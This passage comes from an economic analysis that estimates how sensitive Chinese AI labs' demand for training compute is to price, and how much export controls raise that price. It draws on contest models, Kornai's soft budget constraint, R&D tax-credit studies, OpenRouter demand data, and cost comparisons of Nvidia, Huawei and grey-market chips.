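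x₁ = V × c₂ ÷ (c₁ + c₂)²

The elasticity of China's demand with respect to its own cost is -2c₁ ÷ (c₁ + c₂), which again doesn't depend on the size of the prize. If both sides pay the same price, the elasticity is -1, and demand becomes more elastic as China's cost disadvantage increases.

| China's cost relative to the US | Elasticity | China's compute, compared with equal costs | China's spending | China's chance of winning |
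|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | -1 | no change | no change | 50% |
| 50% higher | -1.2 | -36% | -4% | 40% |
| Twice as high | -1.33 | -56% | -11% | 33% |

China spends slightly less when its costs rise because each dollar buys a smaller improvement in its odds. The United States also spends less because its opponent is weaker.

The argument still fails if the race is more decisive. In an all-pay auction with the same prize (V) and unit costs (c₁ for China, c₂ for the United States), the United States never needs to buy more than V ÷ c₁, the most compute China could buy without spending more than the prize is worth. In equilibrium, China stays out with probability 1 - c₂ ÷ c₁, and otherwise buys a random amount between zero and that maximum. Its average compute is V × c₂ ÷ (2c₁²), so the price elasticity of its demand is -2. Starting from equal costs, a 50% premium reduces China's average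 compute by 56%, because China sometimes decides that a race it will probably lose isn't worth entering.

*Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) models a race in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, much as a buyer of smuggled chips might have to pay more to find the next thousand. The elasticity in this model is still -1 when measured against the average price paid. Demand looks less sensitive when measured against the cost schedule, because raising the whole schedule by 50% for everyone cuts effort by only 18%. But the average price paid rises by only 22%, so total spending stays the same.

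These models leave out much of real competition, including secrecy, prestige and the chance to copy the winner. But they do show that "China must compete" is not enough to conclude that China would ignore the price, because a competitor can respond to a handicap by competing less hard.

### Thresholds and budgets that follow the bill

A must-have threshold, a size below which a model has no strategic value, makes demand inelastic, just as a fixed capability target does for a single lab. The enormous stakes matter in this case because they can raise the buyer's reservation price far above any price the controls are likely to cause.

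Harithas argues that China does not need as much compute as the United States, only enough in one place for at least one Chinese lab to match the American leaders. He used xAI's cluster of about 100,000 chips as the threshold and estimated that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, so one such cluster would need around 2% of them. The government could assemble it by taking chips from other users, so price might have little effect on the largest training run even if China's total purchases fell sharply.

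The threshold changes over time, however. Harithas expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030. If the required compute quadruples each year and FLOP per dollar improves by 30% (Berg and Ho mention both rates), the cost of that compute roughly triples each year. A state with a fixed spending limit would then reach that limit about four months earlier if it paid a 50% premium. Until then, the premium would not reduce the size of its largest run.

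Huang and Patel disagree about whether there is a threshold. Huang says China already has more than enough compute to train a model like Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had just withheld from public release because it was so good at finding software flaws. Patel replies that "any marginal compute is helpful", since it allows a better model, an earlier one or more copies running at once. Scaling laws support Patel's view more, because loss falls smoothly as compute grows. A buyer can therefore save money by training a slightly smaller model with slightly higher loss. A threshold would have to come from how the model is used, such as for a security task that only sufficiently capable systems can perform.

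Demand can also be inelastic if a lab's budget rises with the price of compute. Suppose that for every 1% rise in the price, the lab's backers increase its budget by θ%. The lab buys its budget divided by the price, so the elasticity of its demand is θ - 1. At θ = 0, the budget is fixed and the elasticity is -1. At θ = 0.6, the elasticity is -0.4, and a 50% price rise reduces compute by 15% while spending grows by 28%. At θ = 1, the backers cover the whole price rise and the lab buys as much compute as before. θ counts only budget increases made in response to the price, not money that would have arrived anyway.

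### The soft budget constraint

The best-known explanation of this behaviour comes from the Hungarian economist János Kornai. In *Resource-Constrained versus Demand-Constrained Systems*, Kornai (1979) argued that a firm's output can be limited by physical resources, demand or its budget, and that in socialist economies the limit was usually physical resources. State firms that made losses did not close, so they kept asking for more materials and machines. Gérard Roland, in an appreciation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), writes that this made them "barely responsive to price variations".

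*The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) defines a firm's budget constraint as softer the more the firm expects someone else to cover its excess spending, through means such as subsidies, tax exemptions or easy credit. Kornai argued that a soft budget constraint makes a firm less responsive to prices and can create excess demand.

State help can raise a lab's demand for compute without making the lab less sensitive to price. Take a lab with an elasticity of -1. If the state pays half of every compute bill, the lab buys twice as much, but a 50% price rise still cuts its purchases by a third. If the lab instead expects the state to cover 60% of any increase, the same rise means it pays only 20% more per unit, and it buys 17% less. Kornai's claim about prices therefore depends on the state covering a larger share of the bill as prices rise.

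*Budget constraints, bailouts, and the firm under central planning* (Goldfeld and Quandt, 1988) formalized the idea with a model of a firm that may be rescued. Kornai, Eric Maskin and Roland later surveyed models that explain why a government would keep its promise to rescue a firm, or break its promise not to. Suppose the state values a finished project at $80 million. It would refuse to fund the project if it knew at the start that the total cost would be $150 million. But once a firm has spent $100 million and needs another $50 million to finish, the state is better off paying. A firm that understands this can start the project at full size and leave the state to pay for the overrun.

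That reasoning applies to a half-built data centre or an interrupted training run. It is weaker for the next run, because the state can still refuse to fund it before anyone has spent anything. Repeatedly paying for overruns would also give every other firm a reason to ask for the same help.

In 1986, Kornai examined China, Hungary and Yugoslavia. One reason soft budget constraints persist in state-owned firms, according to Guriev's *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism*, is that the officials who supervise a failing company would rather keep it alive than admit a loss by privatising it. Both works are more useful for explaining why loss-making firms survive than for estimating how much less those firms buy when prices rise.

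A closer example is the state funding that helps chipmakers bear low yields. Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC raised the share of usable chips on its production line for Huawei's AI processors from 20% to 40%. At 20%, getting one working chip means paying to make five. When Beijing helps cover that cost, it is paying for the ability to make chips, but an AI developer that buys them may have no such support.

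### Would the state rescue a private lab?

Unlike Kornai's socialist factories, private AI developers can fail, and the state can want a strong AI industry without caring which companies survive. An official who lets an AI start-up close does not have to explain the loss of a public asset, and several other Chinese labs could hire the start-up's researchers and take over its chips. By Guriev's argument, soft budgets for state firms may even put private rivals at a disadvantage.

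Loke's reading of policy supports this. She says the government is improving access to compute and data across the country instead of concentrating key resources on a few chosen AGI developers. Xi also called for enterprise-led innovation. If Beijing centralised compute in one chosen lab, as Harithas predicted, that lab could probably count on more money when costs rose. The other labs might face harder budget constraints than before.

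Still, a private firm can also have a soft budget constraint. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, Kornai (2014) objected to limiting the concept to rescues of loss-making socialist firms. Gerard DiPippo of the research organisation RAND, quoted in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, expects central and local governments to keep supporting firms like DeepSeek even if the economy stays weak. A lab might reasonably expect cheap credit or a government contract, but to meet Kornai's definition it must also expect that help to grow when compute gets more expensive.

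The state's money is also limited. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) points to a weak economy, indebted local governments and a year-on-year fall of nearly 50% in venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025. It questions whether investment can continue at its current level without clearer profits. Beijing could still fund several very large training runs, but it couldn't spend that money on other priorities, including its own chip programme.

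The supply of chips also limits how much compute labs can buy, however much they are willing to pay. Patel cites estimates that China can produce about a tenth as many FLOP as the United States because it lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines, but Huang says Huawei has shipped millions of chips and that supply is ample. If Patel is right, a group of labs with unlimited budgets would bid up prices and form longer queues, much as Kornai described. Their demand would be inelastic, but they would still train smaller models than they wanted.

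### What past programmes did when costs rose

Governments have sometimes spent very large sums on technology. Berg and Ho put spending on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, at 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year, and spending on NASA at about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo moon programme. These figures show how much a determined state can spend, but not how it reacts to a higher price.

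The US government was insensitive to Apollo's cost before the first Moon landing and much more sensitive after it. In 1961 NASA's administrator estimated that reaching the Moon would cost about $20 billion, and the programme eventually cost around $25 billion. The government paid the extra and met its deadline, because getting only partway to a landing was worth nothing. Once astronauts had landed, each further mission added less. NASA had planned ten landing missions, but in 1970, with its budget shrinking, it cancelled the last three.

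A weapon's strategic importance does not protect the quantity ordered. The US Air Force originally planned to buy 132 B-2 stealth bombers and ended up with 21, at more than $2 billion each including development. We can't estimate price elasticity from this cut, because the Soviet Union collapsed in the meantime and the smaller order itself raised the average cost by spreading development costs over fewer aircraft.

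Goodrich suggests China's campaign against poverty as a model for its "extraordinary measures" in technology. Officials committed to hard targets, relocated nearly ten million people and declared complete victory in 2021. The official number of poor counties fell sharply just before the deadline, and local officials were alleged to have manipulated the figures. A similar campaign for compute could meet its target for installed chips but produce less usable capacity than that number implies. Huang says China has fully powered data centres that stand empty.

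### Military and security demand

Kumar's claim about absorbing costs is most plausible for the armed forces and security services. They do not need to earn a return from customers, and a system needed for a mission may have no civilian substitute. The price elasticity of their demand could be close to zero.

Security demand may also be small. Kumar notes that network security, facial recognition and several other uses can run on much simpler models than frontier ones, using chips China can make itself. Suppose security bodies buy 5% of China's AI compute and would buy the same amount at any price, while everyone else has a price elasticity of -0.9. A 50% price rise would then reduce total compute purchases by 29%, compared with 31% if every buyer had that elasticity. Security demand would have to be a large share of the market to change the total much.

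Capable commercial models blur this division. A private company built Mythos, which found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. If Beijing decided it needed a Chinese equivalent, it could treat a private lab's training run as a security project and pay whatever the run cost. But the military might instead wait for the lab to train the model commercially and then use it. The military would then need its own compute mainly to run copies of the model. Patel points out that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand, and the number of copies the military could afford would still depend on the price.

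## What do measured elasticities of similar demand suggest?

Economists have not measured how Chinese purchases of training compute respond to price, but they have studied demand for several similar things. Company research is the closest in purpose, because firms pay for both research and training runs in the hope of recovering the money later. Studies of AI services are relevant to the compute that serves users, and studies of servers and cloud computing cover much the same equipment.

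### Company research

When governments change R&D tax credits, they change the price firms pay for research. Bloom, Griffith and Van Reenen (2002), in *Do R&D Tax Credits Work?*, studied tax changes and research spending in nine OECD countries from 1979 to 1997, controlling for permanent differences between countries, worldwide economic shocks and other policies. They estimate that a 10% fall in the cost of research raises the amount of research by just over 1% in the short run and just under 10% in the long run. These are elasticities of about -0.1 and -1.

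The two figures differ tenfold, so the elasticity to use depends heavily on how quickly firms adjust. If firms close the same fraction of the remaining gap each year, that fraction is about a tenth, and the elasticity would be about -0.34 after four years, roughly the time since the first US chip controls. AI labs probably adjust faster. Conventional research budgets pay largely for scientists, whom firms hire and dismiss slowly, whereas a lab that wants to stay near the frontier has to buy or rent much more compute every year and can respond to the new price each time.

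A tax credit also makes the whole research budget cheaper, while export controls raise the cost of compute alone. The research elasticity therefore serves as η in the Hicks–Marshall rule, where η measures how far a lab scales back its work when all of it becomes more expensive. The rule also requires a value for σ, which measures how easily researchers can replace compute and can't be estimated from tax credits.

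Some of the long-run response may be research that moved between countries. A multinational firm can put its next laboratory in the country with the most generous credit, which raises research there but not worldwide. If firms often did this, an elasticity of -1 overstates how much they would cut research after a cost increase they could not escape by moving.

Firms also have reasons to exaggerate their research. China gives large tax cuts to firms whose research spending exceeds a certain share of their sales. Suppose a firm with sales of 100 million yuan qualifies by spending 4 million on research. If it already spends 3.9 million, another 100,000 yuan gets it the entire tax cut. Using tax records, *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) finds that reported research rose significantly, but estimates that 24.2% of all reported research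 was relabeled spending, such as administrative expenses.

In an earlier version of the study, Chen and colleagues attributed 30% of the increase in reported research to relabelling. If the same share of the response Bloom and colleagues measured was relabelling, the long-run elasticity of real research would be about -0.7 instead of -1. This adjustment is rough because China was not among the nine countries Bloom and colleagues studied. The Chinese study also doesn't provide an ordinary elasticity, because a firm just below the threshold is responding to a lump sum and not to a lower price for each yuan of research. Reported AI spending in China may likewise respond to incentives more than actual compute does, because a company can book ordinary servers as AI equipment more easily than it can fake FLOP.

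### Demand for one model and demand for all models

Most estimates of demand for AI services use data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers use hundreds of competing models through one API (application programming interface, which programs use to send requests to a model). The data are unusually detailed, but OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models, according to Nagle and Yue (2025). Its customers are also disproportionately start-ups and app developers.

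*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues, 2026) compared models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use, an elasticity of about -0.06. The paper did not attempt a causal analysis, and the comparison mixes price with quality. For example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 cost more than fifty times as much per token as IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro and had thousands of times the use. Customers were paying for a better model, so the comparison does not show how they would have reacted if the same model had become more expensive.

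Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, removed most of this problem by comparing companies that host the same open model, meaning one that anyone can download and run. If two companies host identical copies of a DeepSeek model and one cuts its price, a difference in the model can't explain why customers move. The study used 32,539 daily observations of a model at a particular host:

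| What the estimate allows for | Elasticity | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Changes over time that affect every model | -0.55 | -0.7 to -0.4 |
| The same, plus lasting differences between models | -1.08 | -1.5 to -0.7 |
| Each model's daily changes in demand, plus lasting differences between its hosts | -1.11 | -1.5 to -0.7 |

All three estimates also account for speed and how much text a model can handle at once. Demirer and colleagues call the results preliminary. OpenRouter's software chooses a host automatically for some customers, partly by price, so the estimates partly measure that software's behaviour.

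Even the best of these estimates measures how customers respond when they can buy the same product from another host. Suppose a host raises its price by 10% and loses 11% of its tokens, nine-tenths of them to other hosts. Only 1.1% of its tokens leave the market. If every host raises its price by 10%, nobody gains by switching, so total use falls by about 1.1%, and the elasticity is -0.11 instead of -1.1. Demirer and colleagues give the same reason for expecting market-wide demand to be substantially less elastic than their estimates.

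An undergraduate-style demand model is enough to put a rough number on the difference. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student thesis at New York University, grouped models into 20 products, such as one company's flagship models, and tracked them for 27 weeks. The central equation is:

ln(sⱼ ÷ s₀) = -0.211 × ln(pⱼ) + 0.78 × ln(share within group) + other terms

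Here sⱼ is product j's share of the potential market, pⱼ is its price, and s₀ is the share that goes to none of the 20 products. The groups are open models and proprietary ones. When a single product's price rises by 1%, its use falls by 0.78% on average, largely because customers choose another product in the same group.

If all 20 prices rise by 1%, the shares within each group stay the same, and the ratio sⱼ ÷ s₀ falls by 0.211% for every product. If s₀ is one half, as Lisk assumes, total use falls by about half that percentage, so the elasticity for all the products together is about -0.11, a seventh of the elasticity for a single product.

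That number depends heavily on the assumed market size. When Lisk assumes a potential market of 1.5 times observed use instead of twice, the single-product elasticity moves from -0.78 to -1.10. This is puzzling because, in the equation above, changing the market size shifts every product equally and should barely affect the price coefficient. The half of the market outside observed use also includes people who use the same models without going through OpenRouter, so even -0.11 includes some switching between OpenRouter and other ways of accessing those models.

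OpenAI's price cuts in the summer of 2026 provide a larger test. The company launched three versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol, on 9 July. OpenRouter's customers paid half price for Luna and Terra from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices by about 80% for Luna and 20% for Terra (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026), bringing the combined discounts to 90% and 60%. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, while use of Sol, which had no discount in that period, rose by about 11%. Taken at face value, these figures imply elasticities of about -1.1 for Luna and -1.9 for Terra.

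Most of the response came from users switching models. Luna and Terra's combined share of all tokens on the platform rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Roughly three-quarters of that gain came from other companies' models and the rest from OpenAI's other models. OpenAI's business revenue grew by 32% between June and July, and Fortune (2026) reported that this growth also seemed to come from a larger share of the market.

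The end of the offer gives reason for caution about the elasticities. The price of both models doubled overnight, yet their combined use over the next six days averaged 38% more than during the offer. New models often keep gaining customers for weeks, so some of the earlier surge would probably have happened at the old prices.

### From users' demand to a lab's demand for chips

The market-wide elasticity is the better guide when Chinese labs raise prices at home, because their competitors there pay a similar premium. The larger single-product figures seem more relevant abroad.

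Lisk's results complicate this. A price change moved customers between models in the same group, open or proprietary, about fifteen times as strongly as it moved them between the two groups. The leading open models are Chinese, so a Chinese lab's closest competitor abroad is often another Chinese lab with the same cost problem. But an American host can download the same Chinese model and run it on unrestricted chips. Customers who move to that host still use the Chinese model, but the lab that trained it loses their revenue and needs fewer chips for inference.

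Fast Company Middle East (2026) reported that the Chinese lab Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, had raised its API prices by 83% in early 2026 and had just announced another 8% increase. JP Morgan attributed the increases to accelerating demand, and users appeared willing to pay more for valuable work such as coding. The price increases are compatible with inelastic demand, but they don't measure the elasticity, because demand was growing at the same time.

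DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said in leaked remarks to a meeting that further cuts to the company's API price would not increase use. If so, demand from DeepSeek's users has an elasticity close to zero for cuts from an already low price. They might still react to an increase, since they could switch to a competitor. A chip shortage could also produce the same result, because a lab already serving as many requests as it can gains no use by charging less.

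The remark is about the prices DeepSeek charges, but the elasticity that matters for export controls is how much its demand for compute responds to the price it pays. Even if users ignore price entirely, DeepSeek can respond to more expensive chips by assigning engineers to reduce the compute it needs to serve them.

Training compute is less closely tied to API prices, because its value to DeepSeek depends on what a better model would be worth, including any users it would attract. Liang could believe, without contradiction, that cheaper tokens would attract nobody and that cheaper chips would lead DeepSeek to train a much larger model.

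### Servers, cloud computing and the Jevons paradox

Estimates for computing equipment are scarce. *Price Elasticity in the Enterprise Computing Resource Market*, by Jiang, Lee and Zomaya, found that worldwide business demand was extremely inelastic for servers, whether sold or rented, and modestly elastic for public cloud services. The difference makes sense because a cloud customer can give up capacity at short notice or switch providers, while a company that buys a server usually needs it for a particular job.

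Neither result applies easily to AI labs. Computing is usually a small part of an ordinary business's total cost, so a more expensive server barely changes the price of what the business sells. Compute makes up more than half the costs of MiniMax and Z.ai, so the same price rise would put much more pressure on their budgets. If the cloud result reflects customers switching between providers, it also has the same weakness as the estimates for single models.

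Many people in the industry think demand for compute is highly elastic, citing the Jevons paradox. In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped by more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this the paradox in action, because companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more AI agents.

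A price cut raises total spending only if the elasticity is more negative than -1. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that demand might be this elastic, because cheaper tokens affect how developers design their systems as well as how much people use them. A program that once sent a model one query might now send twenty and compare the answers. If Chinese labs' demand for training compute were this elastic, a cost premium would reduce their spending as well as their compute.

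The figures in Fortune do not establish such an elasticity, however. The fall in price began in 2023, while the doubling of spending began in late 2025. If both had happened over the same period, a tenfold fall in price and a doubling of spending would mean a twentyfold increase in use, an elasticity of about -1.3. But that estimate would attribute to the lower price all the growth in demand that came from better models and wider adoption.

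Customers also moved to better models as prices fell. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, yet the average price OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed fairly constant during 2025. They think a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run, since even switching between hosts produces an elasticity only just past -1. They leave open a larger effect over several years, because firms need time to decide where to use AI.

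Evidence from falling prices is still useful for studying export controls, because the controls make compute more expensive for Chinese labs than for American ones, but not necessarily more expensive than it was last year. If FLOP per dollar improves by 30% a year, one of the rates Berg and Ho mention, a Chinese lab facing a 50% premium pays roughly what an American lab paid a year and a half earlier. Few labs in this position have to shrink, but they grow less than they would have with cheaper compute.

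### A range for the short run and the long run

Research puts η at about 0.1 in the short run. For the long run, 0.7 to 1 is a reasonable range, and the lower figure allows for relabelled spending. Estimates of σ are much less reliable, so the table below varies σ from 0 to 1 and holds compute's share of costs at 0.6.

| | η | σ | Elasticity | Change in compute if the price rises 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
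| Short run, researchers cannot replace compute | 0.1 | 0 | -0.06 | -2% |
| Short run, researchers partly replace compute | 0.1 | 1 | -0.46 | -17% |
| Long run, researchers cannot replace compute | 0.7 | 0 | -0.42 | -16% |
| Long run, researchers partly replace compute | 1 | 1 | -1 | -33% |

After rounding, a reasonable range for the elasticity is -0.1 to -0.5 in the first year and -0.4 to -1 after about three years. It would reach -0.5 in the first year only if labs found substitutes for compute within months, so it is probably closer to -0.1 for a lab that owns its chips. A lab that rents compute on a fixed annual budget is an exception, and its elasticity can be -1 from the start. Values derived from scaling laws are mostly around -0.9, which supports the more elastic half of the long-run range.

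Whitfill and Wu's higher estimate of σ, 2.58, would put the long-run elasticity at about -1.6. The range excludes this estimate because it doesn't account for labs' need to run experiments near frontier scale. Readers who trust the estimate would need to extend the range to about -1.6.

The larger uncertainty is whether government support could make Chinese labs less price-sensitive than these estimates suggest. Bloom and colleagues studied countries where firms mostly paid for their own research, and OpenRouter's customers pay for their own tokens. None of these buyers had a government that might give them more money because compute had become more expensive. If Chinese labs can count on such help, their elasticity could stay closer to zero than -0.4 even after many years.

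The range also applies to all the compute a lab uses for research, and demand for frontier runs may be less price-sensitive if labs protect those runs from cuts. It assumes that labs can buy as much as they want at the higher price, which was not true of H200s in 2026.

By December 2026, Chinese labs had had four years to adapt to the original controls, so the long-run elasticities are the better guide to how those controls affect their current plans. The short-run elasticities are more relevant to a new shock, such as the licence requirement for rented compute that took effect in November.

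## How much more does compute cost a Chinese developer?

How much Chinese training runs will shrink depends on the price rise as well as the elasticity, and the price rise depends on where a developer gets its compute. In 2026 the cost premium ranged from almost nothing for rented servers to several hundred percent for training on Huawei chips.

The table compares each source of supply with a cluster of B300s, Nvidia's top Blackwell chip, bought in the United States at the going price. The grey-market figures use IFP's method for costing a cluster, but with later prices. All the figures assume that every cluster reaches the same fraction of its peak speed, except the second Huawei figure, which allows for slower performance in practice.

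| Source of supply | Date of the price | Cost of training compute (unrestricted B300 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200, exported under licence | December 2025 | 145 to 150, or about 160 with the US tariff |
| Nvidia B30A, refused for export | October 2025 | 124 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT, chips only | 2026, assumed price | 225 at peak speed, 400 to 500 in practice |
| B300 servers, grey market | Late 2025 | 112 |
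| B300 servers, grey market | April 2026 | 161 |
| B300 servers, grey market | June 2026 | 180 or more |
| B300 servers rented inside China | April 2026 | up to 92 |
| Nvidia servers rented abroad | Before 19 November 2026 | probably about 100 |

### Permitted Nvidia chips

IFP starts from a B300 cluster in which servers account for 71% of the cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%. For any other chip, IFP works out how much more of each a developer would need to reach the same peak speed.

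An eight-chip B300 server performs 36 petaFLOP/s, or 36 × 10^15 operations per second, in FP8, an 8-bit number format widely used in training. It rents for a median of $41.24 an hour. An H200 server performs 16 petaFLOP/s and rents for $22.58, so matching one B300 server takes 2.25 H200 servers, which cost 23% more. IFP assumes that purchase prices differ in the same proportion as rents. The H200 cluster also has 2.25 times as many chips to connect and draws 1.52 times as much power:

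relative cost = 0.71 × 1.23 + 0.19 × 2.25 + 0.10 × 1.52 = 1.45

IFP also allows for jumps in network cost when a cluster needs another layer of switches, and estimates the premium at around 50%. More than half of the extra cost in the formula comes from networking, so a cluster can be expensive even if its chips offer nearly the same speed per dollar as better ones.

The B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that the US government considered allowing Nvidia to sell to China and then refused, is a clearer case. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) assumed that it would have half the speed of a B300 at less than half the price. Matching a B300 cluster would then take 1.1 times as much spending on servers, twice as much on networking and 0.8 times as much on energy. The total would be about 24% higher, with nearly all of the increase coming from networking.

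IFP describes both results as high-level estimates, and the H200 estimate depends on the number format. A B300 runs three times as fast in the 4-bit format FP4, which the H200 can't use for calculations. If American labs learned to train in FP4, the same computation would cost four to five times as much on H200s. In December 2025 IFP knew of no lab that had done this at scale. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, was also due to ship in the second half of 2026. If Rubin provides more FLOP per dollar, the premium on an H200 will rise even if its price in China stays the same.

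IFP made its estimate before the US government attached conditions to H200 exports. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* lists a 25% tariff and mandatory testing among them. Chips make up about 60% of the cost of a server in the breakdown by Cottier and colleagues, so if Nvidia passed on the whole tariff, servers would cost 15% more and the cluster premium would rise to nearly 60%. BIS requires an independent laboratory to check every shipment and the buyer to screen remote users. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, applicants must also list intended remote users in China and certain other countries. These requirements probably add little to the cost per FLOP of a large order, but they take time.

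### Two accounts of what Huawei charges

Minutes of Liang Wenfeng's meeting with DeepSeek's investors leaked in July 2026, and two articles give different accounts of what was said there about Huawei's prices. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that the minutes describe Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, a system of up to 8,192 linked chips, as comparable with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems in performance and price. Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks* says Huawei's systems could cost 50% to 200% more. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang reported on them.

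The second account is weaker than it looks. In the body of the article, Liang suggests that a premium of 50%, 100% or even 200% may be acceptable because Chinese firms might otherwise get no compute at all. He is describing the most he would be willing to pay, and only the article's summary table presents this as an estimate of what Huawei charges. His remark is interesting evidence about demand, but it doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek would buy at triple the price.

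The two accounts may also be comparing Huawei's chips with different Nvidia prices. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the Ascend 950DT, the more capable version of Huawei's 2026 chip, and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. Liang reportedly counts four Huawei chips as equal to one of Nvidia's. Four 950DTs would cost about $80,000, twice the American price of a B300. But by April 2026, B300 servers in China sold for almost double the American price, or about $75,000 per chip. The Huawei chips could therefore cost 100% more than an American lab pays for a B300, but roughly the same as a Chinese lab would pay for one. This depends on Epoch AI's guess at the 950DT's price, because the actual price isn't known.

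The four-to-one ratio understates how many Ascends it takes to match one GB300 in training. Ryan Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, modelled both systems and found the ratio reasonable for inference, which often depends more on the speed of a chip's memory than on its arithmetic. Training depends on arithmetic and on constant communication across the whole cluster, so matching one GB300 takes eight to ten Ascends. At Epoch AI's prices, eight to ten Ascend 950DTs cost $160,000 to $200,000, or four to five times as much as one GB300.

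Even at peak FP8 speed, where 4.5 Huawei 950DTs match one B300, the Huawei chips cost 2.25 times as much. Liang reportedly puts the requirement for one of the largest current models at about 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Ascend 950s. Those chips would cost $2 billion from Nvidia or $4 billion from Huawei. Under Ryan Cunningham's training ratio, the Huawei chips would cost $8 billion to $10 billion, excluding networking.

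Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, appears cheaper for the same peak speed, but it has no native support for FP8, the format in which DeepSeek trains. According to IFP, the H200 delivers only about 16% more processing per dollar than the 910C, which implies that the 910C costs some 43% more than a B300 for the same peak speed. Huawei compute may also get cheaper. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek expected to cut the price of its V4-Pro model later in 2026 as Huawei produced more of the 950 series.

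### Costs that list prices miss

Much of the gap between Huawei's peak and practical performance comes from idle time. Huawei reported a respectable utilisation of about 30% on a tuned training run across roughly 6,000 Ascend chips, but much larger clusters fail more often, and one slow machine can hold up thousands of others. For a run on 50,000 Chinese chips, Ryan Cunningham assumes that the cluster makes progress only 40% to 75% of the time. Each useful FLOP then costs 1.3 to 2.5 times what it would on a cluster that never stopped. The figure of 400 to 500 in the table already includes such losses.

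Power adds less to the cost. The CloudMatrix 384, Huawei's system of linked 910Cs, uses 2.5 times as much power as the best Blackwell servers for the same computation, according to IFP. With energy at 10% of a cluster's cost, this adds 15 percentage points at the same electricity price. The 950DT seems to have closed most of this gap for inference. Ryan Cunningham estimates that it uses about as much energy per token as a GB300.

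*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) counts the engineering time spent adapting models to Chinese chips as a cost of the controls, alongside the lost FLOP. That time can be wasted. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but DeepSeek still had to go back to Nvidia.

The cost of porting to Huawei chips is largely fixed, so it affects demand differently from a higher price per FLOP. A $20 million porting cost, for example, would nearly double the bill for a $22 million run but add only about 2% to a $900 million run. Once a lab has paid for porting, each additional FLOP costs the same as before, so the lab has no reason to train a smaller model. But the fixed cost may deter labs, especially small ones, from using Huawei chips at all.

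The delay from porting code to Chinese chips can cost more than the engineers who do the work. DeepSeek could have released V4 earlier but spent months adapting it to chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, according to a report relayed by TrendForce. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year, a lab whose own methods stand still during a three-month port would then need about 32% more compute to match its rivals. Slower chips also lengthen training. Ryan Cunningham estimates that training a model on the scale of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 would take about 49 days on 50,000 Huawei 950DTs and five days on 50,000 Nvidia GB300s.

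### The grey market and the worldwide price rise

Grey-market prices come from anonymous traders, but they are the best evidence of how the premium changed during 2026. Reuters reported in April that a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan in China, or just over $1 million, up from 4 million yuan in late 2025 (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026). The American price rose from about $500,000 to $550,000 over the same period.

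| | Late 2025 | April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price in China | 4 million yuan | 7 million yuan | +75% |
| Price in the United States | $500,000 | $550,000 | +10% |
| Premium on the server | 17% | 86% | |
| Premium on a whole cluster | 12% | 61% | |

The cluster premium is smaller because networking and energy, which make up 29% of the cost, don't carry the markup. (Both premiums use the April exchange rate.)

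Comparing the Chinese price with the American one roughly separates the effect of the controls from the general price rise. If the Chinese price had risen by 10%, as the American price did, it would have reached 4.4 million yuan. About 0.4 million of the 3 million yuan increase therefore reflects general causes, such as the shortage of memory chips, and the remaining 2.6 million is specific to China. Pan and colleagues attribute the scarcity mainly to tighter American enforcement.

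Demand in China was also growing quickly. MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that use of their models had risen as much as six- or sevenfold between December and February or March. Without this growth in demand for servers, stricter enforcement would have raised prices much less.

By June, Nvidia's DGX B300 system was selling in China for more than 8 million yuan, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. That is about 113% more than an American price of $550,000, and it raises the cost of the whole cluster by about 80%. Tom's Hardware puts the American price at nearly $400,000, which would raise the cluster premium to around 137%. Nvidia doesn't repair or support restricted products, so these servers may also wear out sooner. An owner who gets three years of use from a server instead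 of four pays a third more per year.

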